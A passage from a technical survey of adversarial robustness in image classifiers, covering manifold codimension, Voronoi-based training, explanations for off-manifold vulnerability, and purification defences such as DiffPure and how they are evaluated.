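For a fixed number of training points, this goes to zero as the codimension grows. The formula for the tube's volume is exact for flat manifolds, except at the edges. It can be slightly too high for some curved manifolds, but this error disappears as the codimension grows.

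For a flat square sheet, k = 2 and the calculation is short. Suppose that the training points form a square grid, just dense enough for the balls to cover the sheet. The centres of the grid squares are then exactly ε from the nearest training points, so the spacing is √2 ε, and each training point accounts for an area of 2ε². The factor Nε²/vol(M) is therefore 1/2. Since V_D/V_{D−2} = 2π/D, the bound is

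$$\frac12\cdot\frac{2\pi}{D}=\frac{\pi}{D}$$

This is 31% for D = 10 and 0.31% for D = 1,000. For D = 3 it is 105% and gives no information, because the calculation counts overlaps between balls twice. The balls cover the sheet itself completely in every case.

The gaps are near the outside of the tube, where most of its volume is. With D = 1,000, half of the tube's volume is more than 0.9993ε from the sheet. A point at that distance is inside a ball only if its projection onto the sheet is within 0.037ε of a training point, but the training points are 1.41ε apart.

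The theorem has limited implications for attacks because it relies on the balls and the tube having the same radius. If every point on a flat sheet is within δ of a training point, then by Pythagoras's theorem balls of radius r cover the whole tube of radius √(r² − δ²), however large D is. With δ = r/2 and D = 1,000, the balls cover at most 1.3% of the volume of the tube of radius r but all of the tube of radius 0.87r, so an attacker starting on the sheet would have to move at least 0.87r to reach an uncovered point.

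Other researchers study tubes around the decision boundary instead of the data. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) gives a method for estimating the volume of such a tube for a neural network, and *Tubular Neighbourhoods of Pfaffian Sets and Applications to Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds on that volume. These bounds limit the probability that a random input lies close to the boundary.

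### Nearest neighbours and the shape of their cells

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training point. A training point's Voronoi cell is the set of all points closer to it than to any other training point. If the training points form a grid on a flat sheet, each cell is a column that has the same square cross-section at every distance from the sheet and extends in the normal directions until it meets the cell of another class. A ball around a training point narrows with distance from the sheet, so the balls leave gaps that the cells cover.

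Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare the nearest-neighbour classifier with an idealized form of adversarial training. The idealized learner is correct in a ball of radius R, the reach, around each training point, but may behave arbitrarily elsewhere. If every point on the manifold is within δ of a training point of its own class, then every point in the tube is within ε + δ of such a training point.

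- The ball learner is certain to be correct if this point is inside one of its balls, so it needs ε + δ ≤ R.
- The nearest-neighbour classifier only needs a training point of the right class to be closer than any other. Training points of other classes are at least 2R − ε away, so ε + δ ≤ 2R − ε is enough.

The nearest-neighbour classifier can therefore manage with training points twice as far apart. For two parallel flat sheets of dimension k, placed 2 units apart so that R = 1, the exact limits on δ are 2√(1 − ε) for nearest neighbours and √(1 − ε²) for the ball learner. The number of points needed is proportional to 1/δᵏ, so the ball learner needs more by a factor of

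$$\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{1+\epsilon}}\right)^k\;\ge\;2^{k/2}$$

With k = 20, this factor is at least 1,024, and with ε = 0.5 it is about 18,000. A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019), states the factor more cautiously, as 2^(k/2) up to a constant.

The factor depends on the intrinsic dimension, not on the codimension. Neither learner needs more data when D grows and k stays the same. The theorem is a good reason to prefer column-shaped regions to balls, but it does not explain why adding normal directions should make a classifier easier to fool.

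### Experiments with a known manifold

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell support this with experiments. They placed 1,000 training points on each of the two concentric circles and trained networks with one hidden layer of 100 units. They then attacked the networks with a single gradient step and with the basic iterative method, which repeats that step. Averaged over 20 trained networks, robustness fell steadily as the codimension increased. The result was similar with two training algorithms.

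A lack of capacity does not explain this. The boundary of such a network is made of straight pieces. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell calculate that, in the plane, three pieces can be enough to separate the circles, but withstanding perturbations of 0.9 takes at least eight, and 0.99 at least 23. They describe 100 hidden units as more than enough for a nearly perfect robust boundary.

A second dataset, PLANES, has two parallel square sheets, each 20 units wide and 2 units apart. The 450 training points form a grid on each sheet, and the test points are at the centres of the grid squares, 1 unit from the nearest training points. The networks trained adversarially with ε = 1 still made errors under perturbations smaller than 1, and the perturbations needed to cause errors shrank as the codimension grew. The nearest-neighbour classifier made no errors at any perturbation size or codimension tested.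 Larger training sets of 1,682 and 6,498 points made the networks more robust, but they still did worse than the nearest-neighbour classifier with 450 points, and in high codimension the improvement was small.

Gaps between the balls could explain the errors with 450 training points, since the test points are at the very edge of the balls, but not with 6,498. With the larger set, every point on the sheets is within 0.25 of a training point, so the idealized ball learner would withstand all perturbations up to 0.97 at any codimension. The real networks must have misclassified points inside the balls, where adversarial training was supposed to prevent errors.

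Khoury and Hadfield-Menell found a likely reason in a two-dimensional version of PLANES. The adversarially trained network had gradients close to zero around the data. The attack used in training took steps that depended on gradient length, and it ended up closer to the sheets than attacks that ignored the length and went almost straight to the boundary. Training can't correct errors that its attack misses.

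PLANES also favours nearest neighbours. Both sheets appear to use the same grid. If so, the nearest-neighbour boundary is exactly the decision axis, the flat surface halfway between the sheets. A linear SVM would find the same surface, and increasing the codimension from 10 to 500 would make no difference to either classifier.

### Nearest neighbours on MNIST

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also compared a nearest-neighbour classifier with Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network on MNIST, where the codimension is over 600 by any of the usual estimates. Under L∞ attacks designed for the network, the two performed similarly up to ε = 0.3, the limit used in training. At ε = 0.5, the network's accuracy was 0%, while the nearest-neighbour classifier got 78% of the same images right.

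This 78% figure shows that attacks on the network often fail to transfer to a very different classifier. It is not a robust accuracy. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every digit into the same uniform grey image. A classifier can give that image only one label, so no classifier's robust accuracy can exceed the share of the most common digit, about 11%.

An attack designed for nearest neighbours, which moves an image away from its neighbours in its own class and towards those in other classes, did fool the nearest-neighbour classifier but not the network. However, some of the resulting images had begun to look like the target digit. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell show one that they think most people would call an 8, which the network labelled 0 with a confidence of 0.91. Some of the nearest-neighbour classifier's apparent errors may therefore be correct, and the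 network may seem more robust than it is because it sometimes keeps the original label after the digit has changed.

### Training within Voronoi cells

In their 2019 follow-up, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tried to give networks the advantages of Voronoi cells. They replaced the ball in adversarial training with the cell Vor(x) of each training point:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\hat x\in \mathrm{Vor}(x)}L(\theta,\hat x,y)\Big]$$

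Confining each perturbation to the cell around its training point x removes the need to choose ε. Cells are small where another class is close and large where it is far away, and the cells of different classes never overlap. In practice, the attack takes gradient steps from x and stops before any step that would leave the cell. It checks only the ten nearest training points in each of the other classes, because an example can safely move towards other points of its own class.

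The table compares this method with ordinary adversarial training. Average accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, is accuracy averaged over all perturbation sizes from zero to the largest tested.

| Data | Measure | Training in balls | Training in Voronoi cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLANES, codimension 10 | Average accuracy | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| PLANES, codimension 500 | Average accuracy | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| MNIST | Average accuracy | 0.67 | 0.81 |
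| MNIST | Accuracy at ε = 0.4 | 2.6% | 76.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Average accuracy | 0.29 | 0.29 |

On PLANES, training with Voronoi cells instead of balls made the networks more robust but no less sensitive to codimension. Both methods lost 0.07 when the codimension rose from 10 to 500. These results do not support the idea that high codimension hurts because training uses balls.

The difference on MNIST at ε = 0.4 is large partly because the comparison network was trained only for perturbations up to 0.3. When Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained a network in balls of radius 0.4, its average accuracy rose to 0.76, although it did worse under smaller perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the Voronoi network was more accurate under large perturbations but less accurate on clean images. They tested the networks only with the single gradient step and the basic iterative method, so stronger attacks might lower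 the figures for both methods.

Voronoi cells can also limit the attacker in an evaluation. *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary* (Kim, Parviainen and Malde, 2020) proposes an attacker that must stay within both the ε-ball and the Voronoi cell, so that a large ε does not let real images of another class count as adversarial examples. The paper shows that a nearest-neighbour classifier is maximally robust to this attacker on the training data. This follows almost directly from the definition, because the classifier gives the same answer throughout each cell.

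### High codimension without vulnerability

In the example with the circles, if c is zero, the classifier is constant in the extra directions, and an attacker gains nothing from them, whether there are one or 400. Codimension determines how many small effects an attacker can add up, but a direction contributes an effect only if the classifier responds to it. If the classifier's sensitivity to each direction stays the same, the distance to the boundary shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so 50 times as many directions make it about seven times shorter. The volume theorem does not explain why trained networks are sensitive to these directions at all.

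Zhang and colleagues prove a more general version for curved manifolds. Suppose that no perturbation of length up to ε in a normal direction changes the classifier's label at any point on the manifold, and that ε is small enough for every point within ε of the manifold to have a unique projection onto it. If an attacker moves x to a misclassified point x′ within ε, the projection of x′ is at most ε from x′, and therefore at most 2ε from x. The step from the projection to x′ is normal to the manifold, so the classifier gives both points the same wrong label, and the projection is an on-manifold error. The error under attack is therefore at most the ordinary error plus the on-manifold error for perturbations up to 2ε, and the bound does not depend on the codimension.

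Tanay and Griffin's enlarged MNIST digits are a real example, since about fifty times the codimension made a linear classifier no easier to fool.

Pal and colleagues built a classifier that uses the low-dimensional structure of data close to a union of flat subspaces, one for each class. It approximates the input with a combination of a few training images and takes a vote among their labels. They prove that its answer stays the same throughout a polyhedron around the input. Like a Voronoi cell, this polyhedron can extend much further in some directions than in others. On MNIST images scaled to length 1, they compared the classifier with randomized smoothing, a defence that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. Attacks of length 0.4 that stayed inside the polyhedron reduced the smoothed network's accuracy to below 10%, while the new classifier could still recover the correct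 digit. However, they chose this region to suit their own classifier, and randomized smoothing withstands some perturbations outside it.

Adversarial examples also do not require high codimension. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* reports that attacks along an approximate manifold succeeded more often than off-manifold attacks, and Gilmer and colleagues found adversarial examples on concentric spheres, which have codimension 1. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell object that the spheres were under-sampled. In their own example with circles, the network makes errors near the circles even when it classifies every point on them correctly. The sampling objection is fair, but no practical training set could densely cover a 499-dimensional sphere.

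## Why training leaves off-manifold directions unconstrained

In the two-circle example, the classifier's weakness off the manifold came entirely from c, its sensitivity to coordinates that are zero for all the data. The data don't determine c, so its value must come from the training process. Researchers have proposed three sources: the random weights a network starts with, small offsets between groups of images, and directions that gradient descent learns too slowly.

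### Weights that never change

A neuron with weights w takes an input x and outputs w·x if this is positive and zero otherwise. A two-layer network multiplies each neuron's output by a second weight u and adds up the results to get its output N(x), whose sign is the predicted label. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss on a training example (x, y) with respect to w is

$$\nabla_w L = L'\big(y\,N(x)\big)\;y\,u\;\mathbb{1}[w\cdot x>0]\;x$$

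Everything in front of the final x is a single number, so the gradient is a multiple of x. Each training step therefore adds a weighted sum of training inputs to w. If all the inputs lie in a linear subspace (a flat set through the origin), no step can change the part of w perpendicular to that subspace.

Suppose the data lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, and a network's only neuron starts with w = (0.3, 0.5) and u = 1. The input (2, 0) has the label +1, and the network's output is 0.6. One gradient step of size 1 on the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−yN)), changes w to (1.01, 0.5). The second weight is still at its random starting value, and further training on this data would not change it. It doesn't affect the output on the data, but an attacker who moves the input up by 1 raises the output by 0.5.

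Tanay and Griffin's SVMs avoided this because their weights were entirely combinations of training images. Networks need random starting weights so that their neurons learn different things. Mathematicians had already proved that many networks with purely random weights are easy to fool, but these proofs mostly don't apply to trained networks. The derivation partly extends them, since the first layer of a trained network is still random in directions perpendicular to the data.

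### How much sensitivity is left over

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, worked out the consequences for a two-layer network with m neurons. The first-layer weights start as normal random numbers with variance 1/D, a standard choice. The second-layer weights are 1/√m or −1/√m at random and stay fixed. The training data can be any number of points in a linear subspace of dimension k. Let g = D − k be the codimension, and let a be the number of neurons that are active, meaning that their output is not zero, at a point x₀ in the subspace. With probability at least 1 − e^(−g/16), the part of the output's gradient perpendicular to the subspace has a length of at least

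$$\sqrt{\frac{a\,g}{2\,m\,D}}$$

The perpendicular part of each neuron's weights has g coordinates with variance 1/D. Summing over the a active neurons multiplies the variance by a, and the second layer divides it by m, so the typical squared length is ag/(mD). The theorem's bound on the squared length is half of this. With D = 784, k = 20 and half of the neurons active, the typical length is 0.70 and the bound on the length is 0.49.

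The typical length depends on the ratio g/D, so for L2 attacks the codimension hardly matters once it accounts for most of D. Doubling D to 1,568 in the example raises the typical length by less than 1%. In an L∞ attack, however, the attacker can change every coordinate by the same amount, and the combined effect of these changes grows roughly with √D.

A large gradient does not guarantee that an adversarial example exists, so Melamed and colleagues also constructed one. If the network's output at x₀ is positive, the perturbation z is a multiple of the perpendicular weights of all neurons with negative u, minus those of all neurons with positive u. Moving along z raises the inputs of the neurons that vote for the negative class and lowers the inputs of the others. Random overlaps between different neurons' weights weaken the effect, but not by much if g is far larger than m. The length of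 z is at most

$$8\sqrt2\;|N(x_0)|\;\frac{m}{a'}\sqrt{\frac{D}{g}}$$

where a′ is the number of active neurons that vote against the current label. The direction of z does not depend on x₀, except that its sign reverses with the label, so one pattern can fool the network on every input in the subspace.

The theorem requires g to be at least 32(m − 1)log(m²D). This allows only three neurons when D = 784 and k = 20, and about 200 for photographs with 150,528 values. Melamed and colleagues call the requirement a technical limitation of their proof. The constant in the bound on z is also large. If a quarter of the neurons are active and push the output away from the label, the bound is about 46 times the output, whereas a gradient of 0.70 suggests that about 1.4 times would be enough. For an input with 784 coordinates of size 1, which has length 28, the theorem guarantees a perturbation shorter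 than the input only if the output is below about 0.6.

The gradient of the logistic loss shrinks exponentially as the output grows, so training practically stops once outputs reach about log²D. The length of the inputs grows as √D, which is much larger than log²D for large D.

### Two remedies

The derivation suggests two ways to reduce the leftover weights, the first of which is to start with smaller ones. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 1/(D√2) instead of 1/√D, the perpendicular gradient is at most 1/√D, or 0.036 for D = 784. Changing the output by 1 then takes a perpendicular perturbation of length at least about 28, which is about the length of the input itself.

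The second remedy is a penalty of ½λ‖w‖² on the weights. The perpendicular part of the weights doesn't affect the loss on the training data, so only the penalty changes it, and every training step of size η multiplies it by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.02 and λ = 0.005, it halves about every 6,900 steps. Tanay and Griffin thought regularization could prevent tilting when it acts on weights that multiply pixel values directly, as this penalty does.

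Melamed and colleagues tested both remedies on seven points on a line in a plane and 25 points on a flat grid in three dimensions. With default training, the decision boundary ran close to the data. Either remedy moved it farther away and, in most of the examples, made it almost perpendicular to the line or grid. They found the same in a five-layer network on the seven points with all layers trained, although the theorems cover only training the first layer of a two-layer network.

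Their most informative experiment used three-layer networks and two datasets in 784 dimensions: random points on a 28-dimensional sphere, and MNIST digits projected onto their 32 leading principal components. They divided the first layer's starting weights by various factors and measured how far projected gradient descent had to move each of 200 points to change its predicted label. Smaller starting weights made unrestricted attacks and attacks perpendicular to the data subspace harder, but had almost no effect on attacks within the subspace. This is good evidence for the mechanism in cases where the data lie in a subspace.

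Ordinary images lie only approximately in a small subspace. Melamed and colleagues calculate that 95% of the variance lies in 153 principal components for MNIST and 216 for CIFAR-10. The rest is spread over many other directions, where the training gradient is small but not zero. Curvature is a more serious problem. A circle around the origin has only one tangent direction at each point, but its points together span the whole plane, so training can change every weight. Melamed and colleagues leave open whether networks trained on data from a curved manifold must have small adversarial perturbations normal to it.

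### Offsets between clusters

Haldar and colleagues object that the effect disappears if training continues long enough. They rely on a theorem by Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li about networks that classify all their training data correctly. As such a network continues training, the direction of its full weight vector approaches a solution in which each first-layer neuron's weight vector is a weighted sum of training inputs. If all inputs lie in a linear subspace, this sum has no component perpendicular to that subspace.

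The perpendicular weights keep their starting values while the other weights grow without limit, so Haldar and colleagues' conclusion that the perpendicular weights converge to zero is true only relative to the other weights. This agrees with the bound of Melamed and colleagues, in which the perturbation grows in proportion to the output. But the output grows very slowly. If an output q grows at a rate proportional to e^(−q), as the logistic loss implies in the simplest case, going from 5 to 10 takes about 150 times as long as reaching 5. Haldar and colleagues accept that starting weights still matter in practice, where training is finite, but deny that they are the main cause.

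Haldar and colleagues start their own explanation from data that form r clusters. Each cluster is flat and k-dimensional, and a random offset with standard deviation τ in every coordinate shifts the whole cluster. Part of this offset is perpendicular to the directions in which points within the cluster vary. That part is the same for every point in the cluster, so a weight that multiplies it adds a constant to the neuron's input, as a bias does. Training adjusts these weights because they help to tell clusters apart. They call these weights "volatile biases" because an attacker can change what they contribute.

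After convergence, they prove, there is with high probability an off-manifold perturbation z that changes the label and satisfies

$$\|z\|_2=O\!\left(\frac{k}{s\,\tau\sqrt{r\,g}}\right)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\|z\|_\infty=O\!\left(\frac{k\sqrt{\log g}}{s\,\tau\,g}\right)$$

Here s is the share of clusters in the smaller class, and O(·) means "at most a constant times". When τ² = k/D, the offsets are about as long as the distance from the origin to a cluster's centre. In that case, as g grows, the L2 bound levels off at the same order of magnitude as the bound for on-manifold attacks, while the L∞ bound falls to zero.

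For example, with k = 100 and D = 10,000, each offset has a length of about 10 and shifts each coordinate by about 0.1. With D = 1,000,000, the length is still 10, but the shifts are only 0.01. An attacker who can change every coordinate slightly can cancel these shifts. They are much like the weak features of Tsipras and colleagues, which are reliable together even though each is nearly useless alone. The theorem therefore describes a classifier that uses real information about the clusters that people would not notice. It does not show that off-manifold attacks need smaller L2 perturbations than on-manifold ones.

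The theorem's assumptions are also far from any image dataset. The cluster centres must be nearly perpendicular, and the offsets must be neither too small nor too large. With the constants as stated, both conditions hold for two clusters only if k is over a billion. Haldar and colleagues say they could relax some of the constants, but for images the evidence has to come from experiments.

### Tests of the dimension gap

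In one simulation, Haldar and colleagues fixed k at 100 and increased D. They trained two-layer networks with 2,000 neurons on 1,000 points and measured the perturbation size at which accuracy fell to 10%. Off-manifold attacks needed smaller L2 perturbations as D grew, as the bound predicts. The on-manifold share of unrestricted attacks also fell, but the on-manifold share of random noise would fall too.

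They then repeated the simulation with starting weights 100 times smaller, and separately with weight decay, but robustness improved only slightly. The apparent contradiction with the experiments of Melamed and colleagues comes from a difference in the data. Those experiments used data without offsets, so the perpendicular weights were only left over from initialization and could be shrunk without affecting the fit. The data in this simulation had offsets, which cause training to rebuild the perpendicular weights.

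In a test on real images, Haldar and colleagues added a grey border to MNIST digits. A border three pixels wide raises D from 784 to 1,156. It leaves the distances between images unchanged, and a network could ignore it, so any loss of robustness must come from training. Convolutional networks became easier to fool as the border widened, under both L2 and L∞ attacks, though the size of the L2 perturbation needed to fool them eventually levelled off. The L∞ result also held on Fashion-MNIST.

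This is convincing evidence that useless dimensions can do harm, but it doesn't identify the mechanism. The border is the same grey in every image, so weights on it can act as a bias, as in Haldar and colleagues' account. But training can change only a few combinations of the border weights in a fully connected layer, and all other combinations keep their random starting values, as in Melamed and colleagues' account. A black border would help separate the two explanations, because weights on zero-valued pixels can't act as a bias.

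Haldar and colleagues also trained ResNet-18, a standard deep network, to distinguish dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs scaled to 64, 128 and 320 pixels across. The estimated intrinsic dimension hardly changed with resolution, and accuracy stayed at about 99%, but the networks were more vulnerable to L∞ attacks at higher resolutions. This is weaker evidence than the border experiment because an attacker at high resolution can use an enlarged copy of any perturbation that works at 64 pixels, as well as finer patterns.

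### Directions that training learns slowly

*Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that removing useless dimensions does not make networks robust in practice, which suggests that these dimensions are not the whole problem. The paper redefines on-manifold directions as those in which the data vary a lot and off-manifold directions as those in which they vary little. An off-manifold direction in this sense can be useful for classification, or even necessary.

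Their example is a classifier that tells birds from insects. Wing length varies greatly and separates most birds from most insects, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. The presence of a beak varies much less, but it distinguishes the remaining cases. A classifier that has learned to use wing length well and beaks poorly can classify every training example correctly, even though its decision boundary runs close to many of them.

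Gradient descent tends to produce such classifiers because the loss curves more steeply in directions where the data vary more. The step size must be small enough for the steepest direction, or training becomes unstable. Suppose the loss is an ill-conditioned quadratic bowl, with curvature 100 in one direction and 1 in another. With a step size of 1/100, the weight in the steep direction reaches its best value in one step. The error in the other weight shrinks by 1% per step, so reducing it a hundredfold takes about 460 steps.

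For logistic regression and a two-layer linear network, Haldar and colleagues derive convergence times in each kind of direction. If the standard deviations are σ∥ on the manifold and σ⊥ off it, reducing the error in the weights to δ takes a number of steps proportional to

$$\log\frac1\delta\ \text{ on the manifold},\qquad \Big(\frac{\sigma_\parallel}{\sigma_\perp}\Big)^2\log\frac1\delta\ \text{ off the manifold}$$

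They also show that the loss can fall quickly to roughly ν log 2 but only slowly after that, where ν is the overlap between the classes in the high-variance directions. With an overlap of 2%, this level is about 0.014, low enough for training to look finished. If the classes do not overlap in these directions, the classifier has nothing left to learn slowly and is robust early in training.

The proof shows that the stated number of steps is enough, but fewer might also be enough. It also uses the variance within each class, whereas the curvature depends on the average squared value of the feature, which includes the gap between the classes. If every bird has a beak and no insect does, the variance within each class is zero and the formula gives an infinite time. But a feature coded as +1 for birds and −1 for insects would be easy to learn. The quadratic bowl shows that the mechanism is real,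 but training is slow along a direction because the values are small overall, not because they vary little within a class.

### Longer training and second-order optimizers

If slow convergence causes the vulnerability, ordinary training should eventually produce robust networks, and sooner with a better optimizer. Second-order methods such as Newton's divide the gradient by the curvature, so every direction gets a suitable step size. The exact method requires too much computation for neural networks, so Haldar and colleagues used an approximation called KFAC together with Adam, a standard first-order optimizer.

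They trained small convolutional networks on unperturbed MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training set. The training loss was close to zero after about ten epochs, and test accuracy barely changed for most of training, but robust accuracy kept rising, and faster with KFAC. With KFAC and a limit of ε = 0.3, robust accuracy reached about 80% on MNIST and 40% on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, where they trained for 4,000 epochs with Adam only, it reached about 60% for ε = 8/255. They cite 47% for an adversarially trained network and 0% for a normally trained one.

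The attack was weak, so these figures may not hold up against a stronger one, though they would be remarkable if they did. It used projected gradient descent from a single starting point, with a step size of 2/255 and just enough steps to reach the perturbation limit. On CIFAR-10 that is four steps, far fewer than Stutz and colleagues used.

Long training can also disable this kind of attack without making the network robust. As the gaps between the network's outputs grow, the loss on correctly classified images approaches zero, and so does its gradient. Once the correct class's output exceeds the others by more than about 100, the other classes' probabilities are too small to represent as 32-bit numbers, so the computed gradient is exactly zero and the attack has no direction to follow. The near-zero gradients that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell found on PLANES are a milder version of this problem.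 Attacks that use the differences between outputs instead of the loss would show how much of the apparent gain in robustness is real.

Networks with batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network during training, did not become more robust with longer training. Haldar and colleagues explain this with a theoretical result that such networks tend towards equal margins for all training points instead of the largest possible margin. Many modern image classifiers use batch normalization, so slow convergence alone probably does not explain their vulnerability.

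### Where the explanations differ

The three explanations lead to different predictions about simple changes to training.

| Change | Leftover starting weights | Cluster offsets | Slow convergence | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller starting weights | Large gain off the manifold | Little gain | Little gain | Clear gain for data in a linear subspace, slight gain for clusters with offsets |
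| Much longer training | Slow gain | No lasting gain | Gain | Gain in small convolutional networks under a weak attack, none with batch normalization |
| Second-order optimizer | No direct effect | No lasting gain | Faster gain | Faster gain on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST under a weak attack |

A second-order optimizer can't directly correct leftover weights, because rescaling a zero gradient still gives zero, but it may help indirectly by making the other weights grow faster. Slow convergence is therefore the best explanation for the faster robustness gains with KFAC, though the gains do not rule out leftover weights. If the gains held up under stronger attacks, offsets would be less likely to be the main cause, because a network that relies on offsets should remain vulnerable after it converges.

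The explanations are compatible. Models learn slowly along directions in which the data vary little, and a direction with no variation is the extreme case. A cluster offset can make a low-variance direction useful. Shamir and colleagues describe a more active process in their "dimpled manifold" model, in which the decision boundary first moves close to the image manifold and then forms shallow dimples around the training images.

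All three explanations also show why adversarial training helps. Perturbed training images have components in every direction, so the gradient can correct weights that clean images leave unchanged. Haldar and colleagues also suggest that adversarial training reduces the dimension gap to zero, which should eliminate off-manifold attacks. This prediction is too strong for trained networks, because the networks adversarially trained on PLANES still made errors off the manifold.

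The clearest tests so far used networks of two to five layers on data in a linear subspace. The experiments with convolutional networks, including ResNet-18, measured only how robustness changed with borders, resolution or training time. A more direct test would set a trained network's first-layer weights to zero in the directions where its training images barely vary, then measure accuracy and robustness again. Accuracy should stay the same and robustness should improve if those weights are left over from initialization, but accuracy should fall if they encode offsets or other useful features.

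## Projection defences and targeted training as tests of the explanation

Defences can be used to test explanations of adversarial examples. If adversarial examples fool a classifier because they leave the data manifold, moving them back onto it should correct most of the errors. If errors on and off the manifold have different causes, training against one kind should do little to reduce the other. Most of these defences were designed to protect classifiers rather than to test a theory, so they often lack the controls a test would need.

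### What a perfect projection could achieve

Suppose a program replaces every input with the nearest point on the manifold before the classifier labels it. In the example with the red and blue segments, the boundary runs 0.1 from the data, so an attacker who can move points by 0.12 can fool the classifier on nearly all of them. With the projection, vertical pushes have no effect, but the attacker can still slide a point along the blue segment into the misclassified stretch, which is 0.05 long. The error under attack falls from nearly 100% to (0.05 + 2 × 0.12)/4, or 7.25%.

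On a curved manifold, the projection of an attacked image can be up to 2ε from the original image, as in the argument of Fawzi and colleagues. Let E(r) be the share of images that are within r of an error on the manifold, including the errors themselves. The error of the projection defence under attacks of size ε then satisfies

$$E(\epsilon)\;\le\;\text{error with perfect projection}\;\le\;E(2\epsilon)$$

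The left side holds because a projection leaves images on the manifold unchanged, including any that the classifier gets wrong. A perfect projection should therefore not lower accuracy on clean images, and it should reduce error under attack to about the on-manifold level.

In practice, a projection defence can fall short for two reasons. The projection may be imperfect, because the generative model includes points off the data manifold or misses parts of it, or because the search finds the wrong point. Or the projection may work, but the classifier makes errors on points within the generator's range. The second kind of failure would count against the off-manifold explanation, but the first would not.

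### GANs, PixelDefend and autoencoders

Defense-GAN, which Pouya Samangouei and others proposed in 2018, searches for the latent code whose image is closest to the input and classifies that image instead. Stutz and colleagues used the same search to measure distances on FONTS, but Defense-GAN uses a learned generator. PixelDefend sets each pixel in turn to its most probable value within a small range, according to a PixelCNN. The Robust Manifold Defense, by Ajil Jalal, Andrew Ilyas and others, also projects images with a GAN. According to *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, by Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), it also fine-tunes an adversarially trained classifier with on-manifold adversarial examples, which made the classifier more robust on MNIST.

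Attackers soon defeated the first two defences. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, list PixelDefend with 95% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images but only 9% under an attack designed for such defences, which are often called purifiers. They also compared several generative models on one task, detecting eyeglasses in photographs of celebrities, with pixel changes of up to 16/255.

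| Purifier | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 99.4% | 0.0% |
| GAN, code found by search | 97.8% | 10.8% |
| GAN, code found by encoder, then search | 99.4% | 26.4% |
| GAN, code found by encoder only | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| Diffusion model | 93.8% | 90.6% |

The purifiers that preserved clean accuracy best gave the least protection, whereas a perfect projection would preserve accuracy and remove the perturbation. Plausibly, a model flexible enough to reproduce every detail of a face can also reproduce the adversarial perturbation, so its range includes images off the data manifold. An encoder that keeps only the main features loses the perturbation along with some useful detail. The low figures in the last column are reliable because they come from attacks that succeeded, but a better attack could lower the two high ones.

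### DiffPure

Nie and colleagues named their diffusion purifier DiffPure. It first mixes the attacked image xₐ with random noise n,

$$x_{t}=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\;n$$

and then runs a diffusion model to remove the noise step by step. The classifier labels the result. The purifier needs no adversarial examples for training and works with any existing classifier. The amount of noise is a compromise, since too little leaves the perturbation in place and too much destroys the content of the image.

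For CIFAR-10, DiffPure uses a tenth of the full noise schedule. With the usual schedule, this gives α ≈ 0.90 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.32 per pixel, for pixel values between −1 and 1. An attacker limited to 8/255 of the pixel range can change each value by at most 0.063 on this scale. The noise's standard deviation is about five times that limit, so it seems the noise would mask the perturbation.

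The added noise does not fully hide the perturbation. Over 3,072 pixel values, the largest allowed perturbation has a length of 3.5, while the noise along the perturbation's direction has a standard deviation of only 0.32. After noising, a clean image and its attacked version are still about ten standard deviations apart, and anyone who knew the perturbation could tell them apart almost perfectly. The denoiser therefore has to remove the perturbation, which it does by treating it as noise because the training images contain no such pattern. This is much closer to a projection than adding noise alone would be.

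Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images get closer as the noise increases, but their theorem does not establish how close they are at the noise level used. They also prove that the distance between the purified image and the clean original is at most the length of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with the noise. At the noise level used, one of those terms alone is above 26, while the perturbation's length is 3.5. The bound therefore does not rule out that the purified image is much further from the original than the attacked image was.

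DiffPure's reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.6%, compared with 65.2% for the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture. A network trained against L∞ perturbations was 19.2% accurate under an L2 attack and 4.8% accurate under an attack that bends the image slightly, while DiffPure reached 70.9% and 55.0%. If these figures had held up, they would have been strong evidence for the off-manifold explanation, because DiffPure was not designed around any particular attack.

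### Stronger evaluations

An attacker who knows about the purifier needs the gradient of the loss through the entire defence, including dozens of denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory. One shortcut, called BPDA, replaces the purifier with a simpler function when calculating the gradient, often one that leaves the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this works poorly for diffusion purifiers because they make substantial changes even to clean images. The shortcut is a better approximation for defences such as blurring or JPEG compression, which barely change an image.

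Nie and colleagues used a better method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation numerically. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that numerical errors made these gradients unreliable. They instead approximated the purifier with fewer denoising steps and calculated the gradient directly through those steps. Because the purifier is random, they also averaged gradients over 20 runs. The table shows DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under pixel changes of up to 8/255.

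| Attack on DiffPure | Gradient through the purifier | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA, averaged over runs | Simple substitute | 81.4% | Nie and colleagues |
| AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks | Numerical method | 70.6% | Nie and colleagues |
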